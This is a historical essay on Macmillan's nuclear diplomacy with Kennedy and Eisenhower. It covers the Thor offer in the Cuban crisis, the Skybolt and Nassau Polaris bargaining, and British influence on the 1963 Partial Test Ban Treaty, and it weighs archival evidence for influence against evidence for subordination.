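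At eleven o'clock on Saturday 27 October Macmillan told the head of the RAF that he wanted no visible preparations for war. He wanted the bomber force ready to act if necessary, but not put on alert. Two hours later Bomber Command raised its alert level, which its commander, Sir Kenneth Cross, had the authority to order himself. Cross had 59 of the 60 Thors at fifteen minutes' readiness, apparently without consulting the Americans. The US officers at the bases must have known, but Scott Sagan, cited by Twigge and Scott, found no sign that anyone senior in Washington did. Meanwhile Kennedy's advisers were treating the readiness of the Soviet missiles in Cuba as a clue to whether Khrushchev meant to fire them.

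Britain would have lost little by immobilising the Thors, as Macmillan offered, since it had announced in August that it was phasing them out. Macmillan thought the offer might also spare Turkey, where the United States had stationed 15 similar missiles called Jupiters, from being the only ally to give something up. Kennedy worried on the telephone that "too many dismantlings" would lead the Russians to ask about Turkey and Italy as well. Macmillan replied that Britain had sixty missiles, more than there were in Cuba.

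On 27 October Macmillan sent Kennedy a draft message to Khrushchev proposing a standstill. The Soviet Union would stop work on the missile sites in Cuba and make the missiles there inoperable under UN authority, the United States would lift the quarantine, and Britain would immobilise its Thor missiles. Ormsby Gore reported that Kennedy was "not happy" with it. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told Macmillan's private secretary overnight that the proposal was "not yet right", though it might be useful if the crisis got worse. Sir Patrick Dean, the British ambassador to the United Nations, had instructions to mention the Thors to U Thant if doing so would be decisive, but he did not mention them. On Sunday 28 October Khrushchev announced that he was withdrawing his missiles.

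Kennedy did trade missiles in Europe for the ones in Cuba, by secretly promising to remove the Jupiters from Turkey. But his administration was considering that before Macmillan brought up the Thors, and Macmillan's office knew too little to shape the deal. On 28 October Macmillan's private secretary was still asking Bundy which missiles in Turkey were operational and who manned them. McNamara later thought Kennedy's response to the Thor offer was just a polite refusal.

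A memorandum of 27 October by Sir Harold Caccia, the senior official at the Foreign Office, shows how British officials persuaded themselves not to pursue an independent policy. Kennedy had promised to telephone, but Caccia wrote that this "does not mean that we shall be consulted". He expected the president to have made his decision before he rang. If Macmillan then asked for a delay, Caccia argued, it would not stop the attack, and Kennedy would conclude that Britain "had wanted to chicken out". On 22 October Macmillan had told Ormsby Gore that he could not watch the world slide into war without trying something, perhaps a conference of his own. He still wanted a summit on 28 October, but Caccia opposed anything that made the British appear to give way first, and Home helped to restrain Macmillan.

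This comes close to subordination, since Macmillan dropped a plan partly for fear of damaging relations with Washington. But Caccia also expected the plan to fail, and he wrote of damage to relations in general. He may have had in mind the American missile Britain was waiting for, but his argument did not depend on it.

### Did British advice matter?

Ashton concludes that "nothing Macmillan said or did changed the course" of Kennedy's handling of the crisis. The Thor episode supports this conclusion, as does Home's later statement that the Americans had informed Britain and France but had not consulted them. But H. G. Nicholas described Britain as "intimately involved", and Macmillan encouraged this view in the last volume of his memoirs.

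*At the end of the day* (Catterall, 2012) compares Macmillan's memoir of the Cuban missile crisis with what he experienced at the time. Macmillan wanted to rebuke opponents who had said that the crisis exposed Britain's lack of influence, so he built the story around his friendship with Kennedy. The Cabinet Office required changes, and long extracts from his diary skewed the account further. The memoir is unreliable even on small points. It puts the first telephone call between the two men at 11.30 p.m., but they spoke just after Kennedy had finished a speech that began at midnight.

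Catterall thinks the book also undersold Britain by playing down British efforts at the United Nations to secure credible inspections and an American guarantee for Cuba. But Kennedy mentioned the guarantee first, on 26 October, as something the Russians were hinting at, and Macmillan took it up. The inspection mission is better evidence of British influence. Kennedy had heard similar suggestions, but the idea was apparently new to the secretary-general, U Thant, when Dean suggested on 27 October that he go to Cuba himself. U Thant flew to Havana a few days later, and Fidel Castro refused to allow inspections. Britain may therefore have influenced U Thant, but with little effect on the outcome or on Washington.

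Holt also claims that Britain helped to keep American forces in Europe off the higher alert that Washington ordered elsewhere. Macmillan had told General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, that mobilisation had sometimes caused war. But Norstad already preferred discreet preparations, as Twigge and Scott point out, so he needed little persuading. Any influence Macmillan had there came from Britain's position as a leading member of NATO.

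Macmillan may also have steadied Kennedy. *John F. Kennedy and Harold Macmillan* (Ashton, 2022) quotes Kennedy telling a journalist that he felt at home with Macmillan "because I can share my loneliness with him." Nobody can know what Kennedy would have done without those calls. They probably made the week easier for him, but he did not need Macmillan to persuade him to avoid a war.

### Where Britain refused and where it gave way

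Britain defied Washington over trade with Cuba. The United States wanted its allies to join sanctions against Castro, and many Americans regarded the British refusal as a betrayal. The cabinet refused because overseas trade made up 40 per cent of Britain's national product, against 6 per cent of America's, and because ministers did not want to set a precedent. Home won some concessions for the Americans, such as monitoring of exports, but only after a fight with the trade minister. Britain was counting on an American missile throughout this dispute, but it does not seem to have feared losing the missile over trade.

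Britain gave way more readily on matters close to the nuclear partnership. In 1962 France asked a British firm, Foster Wheeler, for a heat exchanger and other parts for a nuclear submarine. Macmillan and his defence minister, Peter Thorneycroft, were happy to agree without asking the Americans, and the Foreign Office thought the legal position was ambiguous. Home insisted on consulting Washington, which objected. Most of the cabinet was outraged, but the sale did not go ahead. The deciding factor for the Foreign Office was "the risks of wider damage to Anglo-American cooperation". According to Holt, the United States then agreed to supply France with a complete nuclear submarine.

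The abandoned sale is a stronger case of subordination than anything in the Cuban crisis. The cabinet wanted the sale, but Washington objected, and Britain gave it up to protect a partnership it depended on. The Foreign Office's phrase covers more than nuclear supply, but the dispute was about nuclear technology, where Britain had most to lose.

American technology also limited what Britain could sell to other countries. Home advised against selling anti-aircraft missiles to Israel, partly because they contained American information and Britain would need permission. The Americans then sold Israel their own Hawk missile without consulting London, although they had promised to. Macmillan accused Kennedy of a "disgraceful piece of trickery", but later withdrew the accusation. Ashton thinks Macmillan reacted so strongly to the next grievance because these earlier ones had built up.

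### The Skybolt promise

Skybolt was an American missile, still in development, that a bomber could launch about 1,000 miles from its target. It would have kept Britain's ageing bombers useful for some years. Macmillan had spent about £60 million on a British land-based missile, Blue Streak, and was willing to drop it if the Americans could supply an alternative. Eisenhower offered Skybolt in 1960 and asked for a submarine base in Scotland, which Britain provided at Holy Loch. According to Time's *Beyond Skybolt*, the United States had promised at least 100 of the missiles.

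American warnings about Skybolt had begun by December 1961, when McNamara told his air force secretary in *GAM-87A Skybolt Revised Program* (1961) that there were limits to what the United States should pay for it. He thought the missile was useful mainly for knocking out air defences and poorly suited to retaliating against cities, because the bombers carrying it might not survive. Britain, however, wanted it as a weapon of last resort against Soviet cities. Thorneycroft later told the Commons that he had heard about rising costs when he visited America in September 1962 (Hansard, 1962). The Americans decided to cancel Skybolt that November.

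The White House's *Last conversation with the President before NATO meeting of December 1962* (1962) is good evidence of what Washington intended before the serious bargaining began. On 10 December Kennedy met McNamara, Bundy and the secretary of state, Dean Rusk. McNamara planned to offer Britain three alternatives. It could pay to finish Skybolt itself, adapt an older American missile called Hound Dog, or take part in some multilateral force. McNamara thought the Americans might later offer something more modern, such as Polaris, on condition that the venture became multilateral if such a force were created. Kennedy was not eager to pay much towards a missile that only the British would use.

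McNamara flew to London the next day for a bad-tempered meeting with Thorneycroft. British newspapers reported a warning that scrapping Skybolt would damage relations (New Zealand Press Association, *Britain Warns U.S. of Rift*). American officials responded by telling reporters in Paris that Britain had had plenty of notice (NZPA-Reuter, *'Britain Given Ample Warning On Skybolt'*). By 16 December, "authoritative British sources" were telling NZPA-Reuter that they hoped for Polaris on favourable terms (*Navy May Become Main British Nuclear Force*).

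### Bargaining at Nassau

Kennedy and Macmillan met in the Bahamas on 18 December, and by the end of the first evening Kennedy had improved his offer. The United States would now pay half the $200 million needed to finish Skybolt. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1962) records him arguing the next morning that Britain would get the benefit of $450 million worth of work for $100 million. He added that the missile would deter Khrushchev well enough, since twenty missiles in Cuba had deterred the United States. McNamara weakened the case by estimating that only 20 to 30 per cent of Skybolts would work reliably.

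Macmillan wanted Polaris in place of Skybolt, and said he was only changing horses because one had gone lame. Kennedy replied that these were "two different races", because Polaris would last long after bombers had become obsolete. He also argued that supplying it to Britain alone would anger France and increase pressure for nuclear weapons in West Germany. George Ball, the under secretary of state, wanted any Polaris force to have crews of mixed nationality, and did not want any country to have the right to withdraw its share. Kennedy suggested a joint study over the winter.

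Macmillan then described what would happen if the Americans refused. Britain could build its own missile submarines in about six years by raising taxes and cutting other defence spending, but this would cause a "deep rift" with the United States. He said he would resign rather than take Britain out of the nuclear club, and Washington would have to deal with a succession of governments like one led by Hugh Gaitskell, the Labour leader. However, he would not do "anything petty", and the Americans could stay at Holy Loch. He therefore gave up his most tangible threat and relied on the political damage a quarrel would do.

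On 20 December Macmillan rejected the American draft. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that he insisted on the words "supreme national interest" and said he would prefer no agreement to the American text, which looked designed "to keep the little boys quiet". He warned that if they failed to agree, Britain would have to make an "agonizing reappraisal" of its military and political policies. He had already arranged for the cabinet in London to meet the next morning. In Ashton's account, he threatened to walk out, and so make the breach public, unless the Americans stopped making Polaris conditional on a multilateral force. Kennedy protested that the United States had always tried to discredit national deterrents and could not start saying the opposite. The two governments announced their agreement the next day.

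| Date | American position on Skybolt | American position on Polaris |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December | Britain may finish it at its own expense | Perhaps later, on multilateral terms |
| 19 December | The United States will pay half the remaining cost | Joint study over the winter |
| 21 December | Half-cost offer stands, but Britain declines it | Missiles for British submarines assigned to NATO, which Britain may use alone if supreme national interests are at stake |

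Britain needed the missile far more than the United States needed to sell it, so the threat should have failed if only military dependence mattered. But Kennedy had reasons to avoid a breach. He wanted Britain inside the European Economic Community as a stabilising influence, and he was anxious to answer the charge that he had broken Eisenhower's word. Home told him that a rift between London and Washington would hurt NATO far more than a row with France. Supplying Polaris was also easier than finishing Skybolt, because Polaris already existed. Macmillan knew that Kennedy valued the alliance too much to let him go home with nothing, as Keohane's account would predict.

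In return, Kennedy got a statement, published by the American Presidency Project, that committed both governments to use their "best endeavors" towards a multilateral NATO nuclear force and to strengthen conventional forces. But the agreement gave Washington no veto over firing the missiles, and the British stalled on the multilateral force, which never came into being. In October 1963 Home told Kennedy that the force "had hardly a friend in the United Kingdom" and obtained a promise that the Americans would go slowly. Ashton's conclusion that Macmillan got the appearance of independence while Kennedy got real control therefore overstates what Kennedy gained.

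The two governments disagreed about what the escape clause allowed. Jain's *A Letter from London. Cheerless stock-taking*, a newspaper column of the time, reported American officials saying that Britain could not use the force alone in another Suez, even if the Soviet Union threatened to intervene. Macmillan and Thorneycroft said it could. At Nassau, Macmillan had cited Khrushchev's threats over Suez as one reason for wanting a British force.

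### Neustadt's inquiry

In March 1963 Kennedy, still puzzled that things had gone so wrong with Britain, his closest ally, asked Richard Neustadt, a political scientist who advised him, to find out why. Neustadt wrote his report for Kennedy alone. It stayed secret for thirty years and later appeared in full in *Report to JFK* (Neustadt 1999). The book's publisher describes the cause as a "massive misunderstanding" between the two governments.

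Neustadt found that each side had waited for the other to move. When McNamara warned the British in early November that Skybolt was in danger, he expected Thorneycroft to work out what Britain wanted instead and ask for it. Thorneycroft thought the Americans should offer him Polaris as a replacement, since they were breaking the arrangement. Neither said so plainly. When McNamara arrived in London about five weeks later without an offer of Polaris, British ministers suspected a plot to end their deterrent.

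The American minutes support much of this. On 10 December McNamara largely agreed with Bundy's suspicion that Britain might never have bought Skybolt anyway. At Nassau Kennedy said he had not realised how the British would react until he saw the aviation minister, Julian Amery, who was so upset that he had taken to his bed. The British suspicions also had some basis, since several State Department officials welcomed the cancellation as a way of easing Britain towards giving up its nuclear weapons.

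The misunderstanding counts against the idea that nuclear cooperation gives an ally influence through knowledge and contacts. British scientists were working at the Douglas plant where the Americans were developing Skybolt, and Ormsby Gore could see the president almost whenever he liked. The British knew a great deal about the missile's problems but did not find out in time what Washington would do about them, and Washington did not realise how much Skybolt mattered to Macmillan's government.

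### Influence over what?

Nassau meets the definition of influence. Ten days earlier the Americans had planned to offer Polaris, if at all, on multilateral terms, but they ended up agreeing that Britain could have it and use it alone. They would hardly have conceded that without Macmillan's threats. Britain also exerted this influence through the nuclear partnership, because Macmillan based his claim on the Skybolt promise and on Britain's history as a joint founder of the atomic project.

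But Macmillan mainly won better terms of supply. The agreement affected wider American policy in one respect, since Kennedy had been trying to discourage national nuclear forces in Europe and now agreed to prolong Britain's for decades. Kennedy offered similar missiles to France, partly to limit the damage, but President de Gaulle refused them. In January 1963 de Gaulle also vetoed British entry to the European Economic Community, which left Macmillan more reliant on Washington than before.

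Nassau gave Britain no new say in how the United States dealt with the Soviet Union or when it might go to war. The Cuban crisis did more to create an opening for British advice, because it made Kennedy more willing to negotiate a test ban. Macmillan was much bolder with Kennedy about the supply of weapons than about war. He dropped his Thor proposal in October, with a nuclear war possibly days away, when Bundy called it "not yet right", but in December he was prepared to break publicly with Kennedy to get Polaris.

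## The test-ban negotiations, 1957 to 1963

Macmillan's other major aim in these years was a treaty to end nuclear tests. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 is the strongest example of British influence in the nuclear relationship, because it concerned what the United States did with its own weapons and not just the terms on which it supplied Britain. But Britain was slow to support a ban, in good part because it hoped for American help.

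### Why Britain would not stop testing in 1958

By the mid-1950s radioactive fallout had turned many people around the world against nuclear testing. In 1954 a 15-megaton American test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. The Soviet Union had been calling for a ban for several years, and at the end of March 1958 it announced that it was stopping its own tests.

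A test halt in the spring of 1958 would have left Britain with a barely proven hydrogen bomb and no American designs to make up for the lost tests. Macmillan therefore resisted a halt until he had secured the Mutual Defence Agreement in July. On 22 August Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries carried out more tests before negotiations opened in Geneva on 31 October. A moratorium then began and lasted almost three years.

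The hope of nuclear sharing thus shaped British policy before Britain had received any American weapon designs. Britain wanted the tests for its own purposes and was not following an American choice, so this was not subordination. But Macmillan could campaign for a ban only after the United States had given him designs that Britain would otherwise have had to develop through its own tests.

Some historians argue that Britain could allow itself "the luxury of arms control" once it had the hydrogen bomb and American help. Richard Moore, a historian at King's College London, doubts in *'So sophisticated and so barbarous'* that this does justice to British motives. He finds that Macmillan literally prayed for a test ban and that even the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston worked to support one. But Moore is writing about 1961 and 1962, when Britain already had the American designs. Macmillan may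 well have hated testing all along and still put getting the designs ahead of a ban.

### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

The Geneva talks soon stalled over verification. Instruments can detect an explosion in the air or under water from far away, but an underground explosion mainly sends out seismic waves, as an earthquake does. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides had concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton, equivalent to a thousand tons of TNT, and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. If the posts recorded an unexplained event, a team might have to inspect the site for signs of a bomb. The scientists did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when to send a team.

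American confidence in these figures lasted only a few months. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, a history based partly on interviews with participants, point out that the American calculations for underground tests relied on a single experiment. In March 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, gave Macmillan new estimates, in a conversation published by the Office of the Historian. About 1,500 earthquakes a year might need checking, up from an earlier estimate of 20 to 100. A country could also disguise a test by firing the bomb in a very large cavern, a method known as decoupling. This could perhaps reduce the explosion's apparent size to a tenth, although Killian stressed that this was only theory. Donald Quarles of the Pentagon concluded that the Soviet Union might be able to conduct tests approaching 50 or 100 kilotons undetected.

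According to Burr and Montford, the new data exaggerated the problem, but nobody knew that then, and a treaty needed the consent of a sceptical Senate. The Americans therefore wanted many inspections. Eisenhower also liked the idea of foreign observers opening up Soviet society. Soviet leaders feared this, regarded inspectors as spies and demanded a veto over each visit.

### Macmillan's quota

On a visit to the Soviet Union in early 1959, Macmillan tried to get round the veto. Khrushchev complained that there were some 2,000 earthquakes a year and that the Western plan would let inspectors go anywhere on the pretext of investigating one. Macmillan suggested capping the number of inspections, with a fixed share for each side. The Soviet Union would then know the maximum it would have to accept. The West could choose which suspicious events to inspect, so a cheat could never be sure of escaping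 detection, even under a low cap. Khrushchev called the idea interesting. His foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, later asked what number the British had in mind, but their foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, avoided naming one.

In March 1959 Eisenhower said he had "a great deal of doubt" about a quota scheme that might allow only 25 inspections for 2,000 earthquakes, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*. Lloyd was thinking of a visit every week or fortnight. Yet by the early 1960s the Americans were themselves proposing a quota of 20 inspections a year, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified events, and they then bargained downwards.

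This meets the definition of influence reasonably well. Washington doubted the quota when Macmillan proposed it and later built its own position around it. But Khrushchev's interest probably did as much as Macmillan's advocacy to persuade the Americans, and Macmillan had won that interest by travelling to Moscow, which had nothing to do with warhead designs. The quota also had a drawback, because it replaced a dispute over vetoes with one over the quota's size, which the two sides never settled.

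At the same meetings in 1959, Macmillan asked whether a ban limited at first to atmospheric tests would be enough. Such a ban would need no travelling inspectors, and it was close to what the three powers finally signed. But the idea was not his alone, since Quarles wanted to steer the conference the same way and Eisenhower was ready to stop atmospheric testing without a treaty if others did too.

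Macmillan later also claimed some credit for the length of the moratorium. "We managed to keep the moratorium from one year to another", he told the Commons in February 1962, while paying tribute to Eisenhower (Hansard, 1962). Jacobson and Stein's account of the first extension, in August 1959, suggests that British pressure mattered less than he implied. The administration had not asked Congress for money to test in the coming budget year, the United States probably could not have held a serious series of tests before the second half of 1960, and Khrushchev was due to visit. Eisenhower would almost certainly have extended the moratorium whatever the British said.

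### Camp David, March 1960

In February 1960 the West proposed to ban every test large enough to detect reliably. For underground tests, the limit would be a seismic magnitude of 4.75, which the Americans equated with about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted this on 19 March, provided that the three powers also stopped smaller underground tests under a moratorium that nobody could police. The Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon disliked that condition. Macmillan flew to America a week later to see Eisenhower, and the two announced that they would accept a moratorium of limited length, so his visit appeared to have rescued the talks.

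The American minutes, however, show that a few days before Macmillan arrived, Eisenhower told his advisers he would offer one year and accept two if necessary. John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, called this a mistake, but Eisenhower said he would go ahead and meant to tell Macmillan "just how far we are going" (Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, 1960). Another record from the Office of the Historian shows that when Macmillan read the American paper, he found it so close to British views that he asked himself the wartime question "is your journey really necessary?" Eisenhower was pleasantly surprised too. He had feared that Macmillan was coming "to try to sell him the full Russian line", according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion*.

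British opinion may still have mattered before Macmillan's visit. Eisenhower told his advisers that if the talks collapsed over this one question there would be "severe cracks and ruptures in the Western position". He must have been thinking of Britain among others. If so, he was already anticipating a British reaction, and the visit added nothing. He also gave reasons of his own, including that the Soviets would run a great risk of detection if they cheated and that he wanted some progress on disarmament.

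At Camp David, Macmillan mostly influenced how the decision was presented. He wanted a joint declaration with a positive tone and brought drafts of one. He also argued for keeping the moratorium out of the treaty. Goodpaster's *Supplementary Memorandum of Meeting* (1960) records Macmillan's two reasons. The West had always said it would not sign anything without effective inspection, and a moratorium inside the treaty could not begin until ratification, in February 1961 at the earliest. In a National Security Council record, American officials later called the result the "Eisenhower-Macmillan proposal", which overstates Macmillan's part in the decision.

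The inspection quota and the length of the moratorium were left to be settled at the Paris summit that May, but the downing of the U-2 ended any chance of settling them there. That August, McCone complained to Eisenhower that the British wanted to suspend all tests, including those too small to inspect. Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* records that Eisenhower disagreed.

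### The Christmas Island bargain

Khrushchev ended the moratorium on 1 September 1961, during the Berlin crisis. The Soviet Union set off about fifty explosions in three months, including one of 58 megatons, the largest ever. Kennedy ordered underground tests straight away, and the joint chiefs of staff wanted tests in the atmosphere too. But the American test islands of Bikini and Eniwetok had fallen into disrepair and lay in a United Nations trust territory, where new explosions were certain to cause an outcry. Britain owned Christmas Island, where it had tested its hydrogen bombs.

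For once, Britain had something nuclear that the Americans wanted and could not easily replace. Refusing them would have caused real trouble, though it would not quite have been a veto, since the United States had Johnston Island in the Pacific. Kennedy also wanted British agreement for its political value.

When Kennedy and Macmillan met in Bermuda that December, Macmillan made what Jacobson and Stein call an eloquent plea for one more effort to break the cycle of tests. He had already told Kennedy that the Americans were to blame for the failure of 1960 because of their "big hole" obsession, meaning the cavern theory. In the end he seemed to agree to recommend lending the island if nothing changed. In early January he wrote again and suggested a summit.

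The cabinet accepted the loan in principle on 18 January 1962, and the embassy in Washington set out the terms the next day. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum Prepared by British Embassy, January 19*, records the British government's assumption that work on the Christmas Island agreement would proceed alongside work on a disarmament initiative. Britain was therefore trading one for the other. Both governments wanted to avoid saying that they had decided to test, so they proposed to announce only that they were making preparations. The British saw that this would immediately raise the question of who would make the final decision, and Macmillan felt sure Kennedy would agree that the answer "should be obscured so far as possible".

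The memorandum also suggested what each leader might say. If reporters asked Kennedy what he would do if Britain thought the tests unnecessary, he could reply that such a dispute was "surely impossible" given their close consultation. A joint technical committee would advise both men, which would help Macmillan at home. But once both governments had agreed that further tests were morally justified, "neither Government would stand in the way of the other" if the other decided they were militarily necessary. The promise was mutual, but in practice it bound only Britain, which was not planning atmospheric tests and was about to hold its own underground test in Nevada with American permission.

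On 8 February the two governments published Kennedy's *Joint Statement With the British Government Concerning Nuclear Tests* (1962). The first half announced the test preparations, and the second called for a "supreme effort" at the disarmament conference due to open in Geneva in March. In the Commons that day, Hugh Gaitskell asked Macmillan whether Britain had a right to take part in the final decision. Macmillan talked about very close consultation, said he did not expect "any question of veto", and gave the substance of the embassy memorandum, which was that neither government would stand in the other's way. He also declined to promise that the tests would wait until after the Geneva conference.

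### What Britain got for the island

Macmillan got an initiative, but a smaller one than he wanted. He would have preferred a meeting of leaders, but Kennedy agreed only to send foreign ministers to Geneva. One American motive for proposing this was to head off Khrushchev, who was about to suggest a meeting of heads of government at which he could denounce the American tests.

Kennedy announced on 2 March that atmospheric tests would resume in late April unless the Soviet Union first signed a comprehensive ban. Jacobson and Stein say the administration included the condition partly to satisfy Macmillan. But Arthur Schlesinger, one of Kennedy's assistants, apparently proposed it, Gaitskell had suggested something similar, and some people in Washington wanted it too. Nobody can have thought the Soviet Union very likely to sign within eight weeks. Kennedy kept the tests to a limited series with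 as little fallout as possible, but he disliked fallout himself and his officials saw no military need for very large bombs.

Macmillan's clearest effect was on the date of Kennedy's speech, which Kennedy postponed from 1 March to 2 March at his request so that the Commons would have risen for the weekend. Macmillan's last appeal over the tests themselves failed. He may have had an opening, because the administration was bitterly divided. The State Department and Kennedy's science adviser opposed the tests, and shortly before they began McNamara, whose department had asked for them, suggested over lunch that they were not really necessary. A British government determined to refuse the use of Christmas Island might have strengthened the opponents. But by January Macmillan had promised not to stand in the way, so he could only try persuasion.

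### Why Britain tested too

Britain held its own test in Nevada in 1962. Macmillan told the Commons that it would bring "substantial technical and military benefits". The previous October, he had promised that the West would test only for compelling military or scientific reasons. George Brown, Gaitskell's deputy, noticed that a substantial benefit was now apparently enough, and said there was "all the world of difference" between the two.

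The archives suggest that Brown was right to be suspicious. Moore's *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962* (2026) finds that the British government was very reluctant to resume testing. Contrary to the stereotype, neither the military nor the atomic scientists lobbied hard for it. Moore concludes that the need for the tests was "fundamentally political: to support the United States", though ministers found it convenient to call them a technical necessity. Meanwhile, British scientists were doing extensive work on how to detect other countries' tests.

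Macmillan's military argument for the American test series was that Soviet generals claimed to have solved the problem of shooting down ballistic missiles, and the West could not risk falling behind. Sir William Penney agreed that a missile defence would need nuclear tests, but thought its technical problems looked insoluble even with American or Soviet resources. When an MP asked how Macmillan could know that the American tests were necessary, he replied that the agreements of 1958 and 1959 gave Britain "a complete interchange of information". The nuclear partnership gave Britain the knowledge to judge the American case. Macmillan used that knowledge to vouch for the tests in public while he was privately asking Kennedy to hold back.

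The Christmas Island bargain is the closest thing to subordination in the test-ban story, but the evidence doesn't quite prove it. The definition requires that Britain went along with something it would have preferred to avoid, and that it did so for fear of losing something it depended on. Moore's finding establishes the first condition. Britain also had much to lose in early 1962, when it was waiting for Skybolt and relied on Nevada for its test site. But ministers could also have wanted to stand by Washington during the Berlin crisis for its own sake, and the embassy memorandum contains no hint of an American threat.

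### Two draft treaties

In the summer of 1962 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which Congress had created the year before, drafted the text that eventually became the treaty. James Goodby, who worked at the agency, describes the drafting in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*, using his own memory and archives in both countries. Ormsby Gore, who had taken part in the Geneva talks before he became ambassador, asked the agency's director, William Foster, not to present Britain with a finished text. Foster agreed, and on 4 July Goodby gave an early draft to a British diplomat, who sent it to London the same day.

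One draft treaty banned all tests and provided for inspections. The other banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed underground tests, so it needed no inspectors. The British advised keeping the limited draft very simple, arguing that the Soviets would accept nothing else. They also argued that it would make no progress unless the public and the Soviets could see that a full ban was a serious goal. American officials were themselves moving toward the same views. The two countries presented both drafts at Geneva on 27 August, and the Soviet Union immediately rejected them.

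The test-ban negotiations are a good example of a partner shaping technical detail. Britain saw the draft early enough to comment, and its comments were sensible. It is hard to tell how much they changed the text, because the American drafters also seem to have wanted a short one.

### The letter of 16 March 1963

The Cuban missile crisis made both sides more eager for an agreement. On 19 December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering two or three inspections a year. He believed an American negotiator had said privately that three would be enough. Kennedy thought the Senate would never accept so few, since it had recently heard his officials ask for twenty. Talks in New York in January 1963 broke down. The American and British delegates wanted to discuss how inspections would work, and hoped to accept fewer inspections in return for better ones, but the Soviet delegates would discuss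 only the number. Khrushchev thought the West had rejected an offer made in good faith.

By March the gap was between three inspections and seven. Macmillan set out to close it in a thirteen-page letter to Kennedy, which the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* summarises and partly prints. He listed five ways forward:

1. The West could offer five inspections through the negotiators at Geneva. A Soviet refusal would hurt Kennedy politically.
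2. The three leaders could simply meet and try to settle the matter.
3. They could meet after officials had nearly agreed how inspections would work, leaving only the last steps and the number.
4. Macmillan could propose a meeting at Geneva himself, which would spare Kennedy the embarrassment if Khrushchev said no.
5. They could take further soundings first.

Under the last of these, Macmillan suggested that Kennedy send someone to see Khrushchev, perhaps the veteran diplomat Averell Harriman "or even your brother Bobby". The emissary could clear up the misunderstanding and find out whether the Soviets would settle at around five. The idea had come from Ormsby Gore, who had recommended on 11 March that each capital send an envoy. Macmillan also wanted to link the ban to an agreement not to spread nuclear weapons, which he expected to appeal to Khrushchev. He wrote of a "very deep personal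 obligation" to discharge before it was too late.

The State Department was unenthusiastic, suspecting Macmillan of playing to British voters and thinking the British soft on verification. Llewellyn Thompson, its chief adviser on Soviet affairs, told Rusk he was "suspicious" of the letter and that Khrushchev was too busy quarrelling with China to think about tests. Kennedy's reply of 28 March largely followed this advice, and Ormsby Gore called the reply "disappointing". But it enclosed a draft of a joint letter to Khrushchev. Macmillan seized on the draft and sent back his own version on 3 April.

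Goodby then wrote another draft for ACDA, which played down the summit and kept the test ban separate from the spread of nuclear weapons. On 11 April Kennedy telephoned Macmillan to go over the text. Kennedy wanted to weaken the reference to a summit, and Macmillan gave way. Rusk, who wanted a separate declaration against spreading nuclear weapons, got it mentioned as an equally desirable goal. The letter, sent on 15 April, kept the most important proposal, which was to send senior envoys to Moscow. When the American and British ambassadors delivered it on 24 April, Khrushchev spent most of the meeting on recriminations, and Thompson wrote that day that Khrushchev would not change his position. But on 8 May Khrushchev replied, with many complaints, that he would receive the envoys.

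This is about as strong as diplomatic evidence of influence gets. The papers show what Kennedy intended on 28 March, when he sent Macmillan a discouraging reply, and what he did on 15 April. Between those dates, Macmillan and Ormsby Gore kept pressing, with help from ACDA and Bundy inside the administration, which is how Keohane would expect a small ally to succeed. But Goodby thinks that without Macmillan's pressure, other officials' priorities might have won in 1963 and Kennedy might have put off the key decisions to a second term. Although Goodby had an interest in praising his own agency, and does so warmly, he had less reason to share the credit with a foreign prime minister, which makes that part of his account more credible.

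A smaller episode in June supports the same conclusion. American sensors picked up a possible Soviet test in the atmosphere. Thompson wanted the White House to make a public statement and send a message to Gromyko. Macmillan advised saying nothing, and Kennedy took his advice. A public accusation three or four weeks before the envoys were due could easily have wrecked their visit.

### Moscow

The main question was largely settled before the envoys left. In a speech at American University on 10 June, Kennedy announced the talks and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others refrained. On 2 July Khrushchev said for the first time that he could accept a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water without a halt to underground testing. Such a ban did not need inspections, so Macmillan's compromise of five became irrelevant.

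Harriman led the American team and Lord Hailsham, the science minister, led the British one. The talks ran from 15 to 25 July, and the negotiators worked from the previous August's draft of a limited ban. According to Ruane, Ashton thinks Britain had only a "watching brief" in Moscow while the two superpowers bargained. American aims also went well beyond anything Britain had proposed. Kennedy told Harriman to sound out Khrushchev about joint action against the Chinese nuclear programme, but Khrushchev did not take up the suggestion.

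During the talks Kennedy also wrote to de Gaulle, in effect offering technical help with French testing if France gave up tests in the atmosphere. De Gaulle refused. Kennedy was evidently prepared to give some nuclear assistance to a country other than Britain to get the treaty he wanted.

The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August. Macmillan wrote in his diary that he had wept for joy when he heard that the negotiators had initialled it. The comprehensive ban he had wanted more was out of reach, which ACDA's *Comprehensive Test Ban*, an internal history, attributes to the unresolved dispute over verifying underground tests. Jacobson and Stein argue that American policy was never flexible enough to find out how far the Soviets would go, and some of the British and American negotiators agreed. But Khrushchev admitted in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the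 Soviet Union was. Given that fear, he probably would not have welcomed five inspections a year, or perhaps even three when the time came.

### Whose treaty was it?

Macmillan's admirers give him most of the credit. They say he correctly judged the signals from Moscow, coaxed the Americans along and took the step that led to the joint letter. The New York Journal of Books review of Christopher Sandford's *Harold and Jack* describes Macmillan as the crusader and grand strategist and Kennedy as the tactician, and reports the book's claim that their friendship helped save the world.

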